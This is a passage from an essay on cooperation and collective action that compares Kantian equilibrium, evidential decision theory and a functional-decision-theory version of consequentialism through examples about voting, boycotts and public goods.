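Roemer (2018) shows that this reflects a general pattern in games where more effort by others always helps each player, or always harms her. If the payoffs vary smoothly and nobody is at the lowest or highest possible effort, a Nash equilibrium in such a game is always wasteful, meaning that some other combination of efforts would make some people better off and nobody worse off. A simple Kantian equilibrium, where one exists, is never wasteful in this sense. The result covers both free riding on public goods, where people do too little, and overfishing, where they do too much.

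Roemer insists that cooperating is not the same as being altruistic. Two hunters may work together to catch a deer because each wants to eat. Among the ten people, a cooperator and an altruist would act the same way, since someone who cared equally about all ten would also choose an effort of 4. They might act differently at the lawn. An altruist who knew that five others were crossing would join them, because that adds 1 to the total, whereas someone choosing between "we all cross" and "we all keep off" would keep off.

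When people's circumstances differ, it is unclear what counts as doing the same thing. *Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer 2010) counts people as doing the same thing when they change their contributions by the same factor, and requires that nobody want everyone to make such a change. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo 2026) gives an example in which this rule leaves someone worse off. Two people have incomes of 1 and 3, and each person's payoff is the total contribution to a public good multiplied by the income she keeps. Grillo proposes treating contributions as alike if they give both people the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. The last row of the table shows the result for this example.

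| | Poorer person gives | Her payoff | Richer person gives | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Same factor (Roemer) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Equal gains (Grillo) | 0.19 | 1.625 | 1.81 | 2.375 |

Under Roemer's definition, each person gives half her income. This leaves the poorer one worse off than if nobody had cooperated, even though it sounds fair. Under Grillo's definition, both benefit, but applying it requires comparing how much two people gain, and economists often doubt that such comparisons make sense. As with the lawn, the answer depends on which acts we first decide to count as the same.

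Even when everyone is alike, a self-interested person has a reason not to ask Roemer's question. If the other nine choose an effort of 4, she gets 14.48 by choosing 0.4, compared with 8 by choosing 4. If she chooses 4 and they choose 0.4, she gets −4.96 while each of them gets 2.96. Choosing 4 gets her 8 only if the others also choose 4, and Roemer's definition gives her no reason to expect that they will.

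## Generalising through evidence or a shared way of deciding

Decision theory might give Roemer's cooperator a reason to expect others to join her. If people facing the same choice are alike, her choice may be evidence of what the others will do, which matters under EDT. Or their choices may come from similar decision procedures, which matters under FDT. Either way, she could take the question "what if everyone did that?" seriously while still evaluating her own act, without first looking for the best code of rules. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) develops the evidential approach. Greene and Levinstein reject that approach and build a moral theory on FDT instead.

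### Goods that come in lumps

Both approaches are meant for problems where many contributions together achieve something but a single one usually achieves nothing. A factory farm does not raise fewer animals every time a customer skips a meal of meat, and most elections would have the same winner if any one voter had stayed at home. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* calls the goods in such problems "lumpy".

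The usual consequentialist answer is that a contribution can have good *expected* consequences even if it will probably make no difference. Suppose a farm raises 1,000 fewer animals each time its sales fall by another 1,000. A customer who has no idea how close sales are to the next step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the cut, so by not buying she spares one animal on average. This reasoning is causal, and it depends on her ignorance. If she knows that 500 more people would have to stop buying before the farm reacted, her refusal achieves nothing. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, denies that every collective problem has steps of this kind. He also denies that contributing always maximises expected value in those that do, since some involve infinities.

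According to *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, nearly everyone in this debate has assumed CDT for more than four decades. The alternative is to judge acts by one of two formulas:

Evidential: EV(A) = Σ P(W | A) × V(W)

Causal: EV(A) = Σ P(A > W) × V(W)

W is a complete possible world and V(W) is its moral value. An act is right if no alternative has a higher expected value. The probabilities may be objective, supported by the agent's evidence, or her own degrees of confidence, so the same act can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

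To show how little correlation EDT needs, the paper borrows a version of the prisoner's dilemma from David Lewis. Each prisoner gets $1,000 if she informs on the other, plus $1,000,000 if the other stays silent. Let *c* be the probability that they choose alike. The evidential values for a prisoner who cares only about her own money are:

Staying silent: *c* × $1,000,000

Informing: *c* × $1,000 + (1 − *c*) × $1,001,000

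Silence is better when *c* is greater than 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. So two prisoners should both stay silent even if they are only slightly more likely to match than to differ.

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't yet show that consequentialists need EDT, since a prisoner who cared equally about both prisoners would stay silent under CDT too, as in Schwarz's example. Lumpy goods, which increase only when enough people contribute, are a harder case, because a contribution that makes no difference wastes effort however much she cares about other people.

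### One vote in a safe state

In the main example of *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, Daisy is a much better presidential candidate than Donald, and voting for her would cost the agent a couple of hours of work. The agent lives in New Jersey. Forecasters expect Daisy to get between 56% and 64% of the vote there and give her well over a 99% chance of carrying the state. (These were the figures in *The Economist*'s forecast for Joe Biden in 2020.)

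To see what CDT can offer, suppose a victory for Daisy is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in all, and the lost work is worth $50. An optimistic estimate from 2007 gives a voter in a closely fought state a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the whole election. Her vote is then worth $3,000 on average, so a causal consequentialist should cast it. If the chance in New Jersey is 1 in 100 billion, a vote there is worth 30 cents, and she should go to work.

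She might also influence other people, though the example stipulates that she probably won't. If voting and talking about it gave her a 1 in 50 chance of getting a friend in a closely fought state to vote for Daisy, that would add $60 and make voting worthwhile. But she could perhaps get the same result by talking to her friend without voting herself.

People may also underestimate how much individuals affect collective problems. Lewis, Srna and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems*. Correcting that mistake would lead some people to contribute on causal grounds alone. It wouldn't give the voter in New Jersey a causal reason to vote, because that voter's impact is tiny.

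An evidentialist asks how much more likely Daisy is to win given that the agent votes for her. Members of the same demographic groups tend to vote alike, and some people who resemble the agent live in closely contested states. The agent's vote can therefore be evidence of other votes for Daisy in those states, even though it hardly affects the result.

Suppose voting would give Daisy evidence of 1,000 extra votes, 200 of them in closely fought states. At $3,000 each, those 200 votes are worth $600,000. The formula adds up the value of whole worlds, so it must also include the work that all these people miss, about $50,000. The gain is still far larger, so she should vote.

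Counting everyone's costs narrows the difference between the theories, however. Suppose a voter in a closely fought state has a vote that is evidence of 1,000 other votes there. The correlation multiplies both the benefit and the cost by about 1,000. Under either theory, she should vote if a vote costs less than $3,000 and stay at home if it costs more. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* claims that the case for voting in such states is stronger on evidential grounds, which is true of the total gain but not of the ratio of gain to cost. EDT changes what an impartial agent should do mainly where the correlated choices do more good than her own, as in New Jersey, or where they cross a threshold that one choice cannot reach. For example, if her refusal to buy meat is evidence of 1,000 other refusals, the farm that needs 500 refusals before it cuts production will cut it.

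### How much evidence is one vote?

One objection is that a voter already has polls, past results and expert analysis, next to which her own vote is negligible evidence. We can calculate how much evidence her vote provides in a simple case. Suppose the agent wonders how many of a million people like her will vote. She first treats every turnout rate as equally likely, and she regards herself as a random member of the group. If she has already learned the choices of *n* other members, the turnout rate she expects is higher by 1/(*n* + 3) given that she votes than given that she abstains.

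| Similar people whose choices she knows | Extra votes she should expect if she votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 333,333 |
| 1,000 | 997 |
| 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

Her own vote therefore still carries a lot of evidential weight after a good poll of 1,000 people, but very extensive data would remove nearly all of it. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* adds that more information can also strengthen a correlation. For example, she might discover that she has voted for the winner in every past election, or that other voters are weighing the same considerations. In closely fought states, the outcome also usually stays uncertain until the votes are counted.

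The calculation also assumes that she has no special knowledge of herself, and the tickle defence is an objection to this assumption. If she already knows that she feels enthusiastic about Daisy and has never missed an election, she can infer that people like her will probably turn out. Her vote is further evidence of this only if it depends on more than the feelings and habits she can observe, for example on how people with those feelings reason when it is raining. The paper mentions the tickle defence only briefly, but an evidential case for voting has to answer it.

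Her vote might also be bad news, because if Daisy's tax plans bring the agent to the polls, they may bring out Donald's supporters too. If her vote indicated 1,000 more votes on each side, the good news would disappear, leaving only the small chance that her own vote decides the election. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that an exact balance is unlikely, and that many collective problems have no organised opposition. Both points are fair, but even a partial balance weakens the argument. With 1,000 extra votes for Daisy and 900 for Donald, the net gain is 100 votes, while 1,900 people miss work.

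A stranger case is an undecided voter who chooses more or less at random but has always backed the loser. Given this record, Daisy is more likely to win if he votes for Donald, so under EDT he should vote for Donald to get good news about Daisy. The paper accepts this as odd but unsurprising, and points out that most people can't be like this voter. If one person in a group of ten always chooses differently from the other nine, each of those nine still makes the same choice as eight others.

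This reply limits how often EDT gives such advice but does not improve the advice. The voter knows that his ballot will count for Donald and that the other ballots will be the same whatever he writes on his.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* accepts that members of small and distinctive groups may have no evidential reason to vote. If the factors that motivate them are peculiar to the group, their votes are little evidence of how anyone else will vote, and the group may be too small to affect the result. So a citizen with unusual concerns would have less reason to vote than one with common concerns, even if both ballots had the same chance of being decisive. Few people who think that citizens have a duty to vote would make that duty depend on how typical a citizen's concerns are.

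### The voter's illusion

People seem to treat their own choices as signs of what others will choose. Those who behave in a certain way tend to think that behaviour is more common than others think it is, which psychologists call the "false consensus effect". This need not be irrational. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites research in which people estimated how common a response was more accurately after being asked for their own. The effect also has other sources, such as spending time mainly with like-minded people.

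In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether this influences the decision to vote. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about who determines the margin of victory in an election. According to an anonymous summary, Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, participants imagined supporting one of two parties in a country with four million supporters of each party and four million independents. On one theory, both parties' supporters would turn out in equal numbers and the independents would decide the result. On the other, the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win.

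A single vote has the same causal impact whether or not supporters' turnout decides the election. But if it does, a supporter who votes can take her own vote as a sign that others like her will vote and that her party will win. More participants said they would vote when they had read the theory that supporters' turnout decides the election.

The paper's other experiment makes this harder to see as wisdom. In it, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water, exercised, and then held it in the water again. Some had heard that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others had heard the opposite. Their tolerance changed in the direction they had been told indicated a long life, so they were behaving like the agent who buys multivitamins as a sign of good genes.

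The voting experiment doesn't show that people accept EDT on reflection. Wikisum reports that participants who read about supporters' turnout were also more likely to think their vote would affect other supporters. They may have been reasoning causally from a false belief, which is why Quattrone and Tversky spoke of an "illusion". Some may have felt a stronger duty to do their share when their side's efforts would decide the result. The election was also imaginary, so participants only had to say they would vote, which is easier than voting.

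### Known votes and a coming depression

Greene and Levinstein think that EDT supports generalising only by accident. They return to Molly, who prefers Stephen to Leopold. If she is certain that Stephen's other supporters will vote, her vote gives her no evidence about what they will do, so under EDT she may stay at home. Yet people who ask "what if everyone did that?" want to do their part even, and perhaps especially, when they know that others are doing theirs.

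An evidentialist could accept this result. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* presents EDT as a compromise between asking only what we should all do together, which can require pointless sacrifices, and taking everyone else's behaviour as given. On this view, it is reasonable that the duty to contribute disappears once the outcome is certain. But Molly may then benefit from the others' effort in the very situation where people usually complain about free riders.

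Greene and Levinstein's other example turns EDT against a good candidate. Molly thinks that Stephen would govern better, but that he will probably win only if a severe depression is already on its way. Suppose that a win for Stephen is worth 10 and a depression costs 100. If he wins, the probability of a depression is 0.9, and if Leopold wins, it is 0.1. To keep the numbers simple, let Molly's vote be strong enough evidence of other votes to raise the probability of a win for Stephen by 0.05. It then raises the probability of a depression by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. By the evidential formula, voting changes the expected value by:

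0.05 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = −3.5

She should therefore not vote for the better candidate, even though no vote can cause or prevent a depression. Leaving the depression out of the calculation gives a gain of 0.5.

The objection works only if Molly's vote gives her new evidence about the economy. Suppose the signs of a depression make people worry about their jobs, and this worry draws them to Stephen. Molly can notice her own worry before she votes. Her vote may still be evidence of whether worried people turn out, but not of whether their worries are justified. In that case, EDT can count the other votes and ignore the depression. It gives the wrong answer only if the economy influences her in a way she can't detect, and then the example is as damaging to EDT as the multivitamin case.

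### Generalised act consequentialism

Greene and Levinstein propose keeping consequentialism's account of which outcomes are good but replacing its decision theory. Under their *generalised act consequentialism*, an act is right if its expected moral value, calculated using FDT, is at least as high as that of any alternative. Molly asks what would happen if her decision procedure selected staying at home wherever people use it or a similar one, rather than what would happen if she stayed at home.

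Greene and Levinstein compare the proposal to the introduction of expected utility theory. In the comparison, a doctor called Beverley has never heard of expected utility. Her patient has an irritating skin condition. One drug will relieve it safely, while the other will very likely cure it but might kill him. If she follows the rule "Choose whatever will probably turn out better", she must prescribe the dangerous drug, so she adds an exception for disasters, and soon finds a case that needs another. Expected utility theory replaced such ad hoc fixes with a single calculation. Greene and Levinstein see Hooker's 90% and the rule about preventing disasters as similar fixes, and hope that FDT can replace them.

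The theory doesn't depend on FDT being the right account of rational self-interest. Greene and Levinstein try to show only that FDT is a good basis for a morality that generalises, not that it is rational to cooperate with a twin. Someone could therefore take both of Newcomb's boxes for her own benefit and still use FDT to decide what she owes to others. She would need a moral reason for counting links between people that she thinks are irrelevant to her own interests.

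A boycott of a drinks company illustrates the reasoning. LexCorp makes a cola that Jimmy enjoys and powers its factories with a mine whose dangerous chemicals make local people sick. The harm comes from the mine's presence, so digging up slightly less would help nobody. The company would close the mine only if a very large boycott made it unprofitable, which is extremely unlikely. Jimmy is looking at a can in a shop.

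A causal consequentialist reasons that the mine will stay open whether or not he buys the can, so he may as well enjoy it. Jimmy's reasoning under the new theory is as follows:

1. Suppose the theory allowed him to buy the can. Everyone who decides in a similar way would keep buying from LexCorp and companies like it, and the harm would continue.
2. Suppose it told him to refrain. All of these people would refrain, and together they might make the mine unprofitable.
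3. The chance of closing the mine is worth more than the pleasure they would all give up.
4. It is therefore better if the theory tells him to refrain, so he leaves the can on the shelf.

The third step depends on how many people decide as Jimmy does. Suppose each person who refrains gives up 1, and closing the mine is worth 50 million. If a million similar people would have a 10% chance of closing it by refraining, the expected gain is 5 million and they give up 1 million in total. If there are only 1,000 of them, they have no real chance and would give up 1,000 for nothing, so Jimmy should buy the cola. Greene and Levinstein accept this. They think a consequentialist who generalises has no reason to object to an act that would have the best results even if everyone relevantly similar did it.

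### Who counts as similar?

Few people decide in exactly the same way, so the theory needs a standard of similarity. Greene and Levinstein add a parameter, *sim*, that determines which procedures vary together when the agent supposes a different output. These can range from only exact copies of her procedure to every decision procedure anywhere. Molly could generalise over Stephen's supporters, since she doesn't mind if Leopold's stay at home, or over all possible voters, since democracy might fail if nobody voted.

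Greene and Levinstein let the choice of *sim* depend partly on the verdicts one wants. They suggest adjusting it until the theory fits our moral convictions, and they consider this flexibility a virtue. But they criticise rule consequentialists for arbitrariness, even though Hooker and Fletcher defended the 90% figure in much the same way, by pointing to its plausible results. Hooker's theory has one rate for all codes, whereas a standard of similarity has to cover every pair of decision procedures, which leaves far more room to fit it to the answers one already favours. Two theorists who agree about the value of cola, the harm of the mine and the facts about LexCorp's customers can still reach opposite verdicts on Jimmy by choosing different standards.

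The theorist could reduce the arbitrariness by choosing one standard and applying it to every case. If the standard that makes Jimmy refrain also implied that nobody may become a dentist, that would count against the standard. Greene and Levinstein give up this constraint when they let Molly generalise over whichever group she wishes.

If the parameter describes how other people's decisions really depend on the agent's procedure, as in the story of the twins, a theorist can't set it to suit her moral convictions. If she can set it freely, the closing of the mine need not depend on Jimmy's procedure. Jimmy is then imagining a better world in which certain people act alike, which is close to the reasoning in Singer's generalisation argument. Someone who cares only about consequences needs a reason why those imaginary consequences matter. Fairness might provide one, but then fairness, rather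 than FDT, would be the reason not to free ride.

### How many voters decide alike?

Even if *sim* describes a real dependence, votes can be correlated without it. Two people of the same age, education and income may both vote for Stephen, one out of family habit and the other because of his manifesto. An evidentialist can count this correlation, but under FDT Molly can count it only if those voters decide in a similar way to her. Voting statistics don't show how many people do, because they record how people voted and not how they decided.

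The condition can be demanding. Suppose that in a safe state with four million voters, 60% (2.4 million) support Stephen and the other 1.6 million support Leopold. If 1% of Stephen's supporters, or 24,000 people, decided as Molly does and all stayed at home, he would still win by 776,000 votes. He would lose only if more than a third of his supporters, or 800,000 people, stayed at home. It is hard to believe that so many of them reason as Molly does when she applies this theory, because most people have never considered what else depends on their decision procedure. If they don't, she may stay at home unless enough similar voters live in states where the result is close.

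In a close election, the number of people who decide alike matters much less. Greater similarity again multiplies both the benefits and the costs, so a vote that is worth casting when 24,000 people decide alike is usually worth casting when only one does. The causal argument already covers these cases. Generalised act consequentialism makes its distinctive recommendations when thresholds are large, such as the margin in a safe state or the sales that LexCorp would have to lose, and those are the cases where it needs the most people to decide alike.

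### Choices that are already known

Greene and Levinstein criticise what EDT recommends to Molly once she is certain that others will vote, so their own theory should give a better recommendation in that case. Whether it does depends on how she knows that the others will vote.

Suppose that on the evening before the election, each of Stephen's supporters is certain that all the others will vote. Because they all have the same information, Molly considers what would happen if everyone with that information stayed at home. Stephen would lose, so she votes. EDT cannot give this result, because she assigns a probability of 1 to the others voting, and conditioning on either of her acts leaves that probability unchanged.

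Now suppose that Molly has not yet voted when she learns from an official count that Stephen has already won. The people who elected him voted without knowing this, so he would still have won if everyone who knew it had stayed at home. Molly may therefore stay at home too, unless *sim* also connects her decision with theirs. Even then, she would have to suppose that votes she knows officials have counted were never cast. Versions of FDT that hold observed facts fixed do not permit this, just as they do not permit someone facing transparent boxes in Newcomb's problem to suppose that the million they can see is not there.

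Generalised act consequentialism can also explain why people judged John more harshly for using the fishing hook when the other holidaymakers wanted it too. If his procedure permitted using the hook, people who wanted it and decided as he does would use it, but people with no interest in it would not. This explanation works only if John, who knows that the others refused to use the hook, may still suppose that they would have chosen differently. Under EDT he has no reason to refrain from using the hook, whether or not the others wanted it.

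### Changing conditions

Molly may at least respond to what she learns about the world, which was difficult for people brought up with a fixed rule about taking pebbles from a beach. Under generalised act consequentialism, a visitor's decision procedure takes her present beliefs into account, so the verdict changes as soon as she hears about the crowds. Suppose each pebble is worth 1 to the person who takes it, and the beach suffers damage of 5,000 if more than 2,000 pebbles are taken. If 500 similar people visit and take one each, they gain 500. If 3,000 visit and take one each, the total is 3,000 − 5,000 = −2,000, so the visitor leaves the pebbles alone.

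But if all 3,000 visitors take nothing, they pass up 2,000 pebbles they could have taken without damage. To do better, they would have to act differently from one another. Greene and Levinstein illustrate this with a decision about having children. Umberto believes that half the population decides as he does and that the other half will have one child each on average. If more than a third of the people in his half have children, there will be an environmental catastrophe. He concludes that the theory should recommend children only to the third who want them most. If he is among them, he may have a child, and otherwise he should not.

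That is a sensible solution, but Umberto cannot reach it by comparing single acts. Suppose each level of desire is a separate input to the procedure, and he expects people at every other level to have children. The catastrophe will then happen whatever people at his level do, so each of them may as well have a child. People at all the other levels can reason the same way, and together they bring about the catastrophe. With the full version of FDT, which ranks whole policies, Umberto can compare "everyone has a child" with "only the keenest third do" and choose the better one. He no longer needs society to teach him a code, but he is choosing a policy and then doing what it assigns to someone with his desires.
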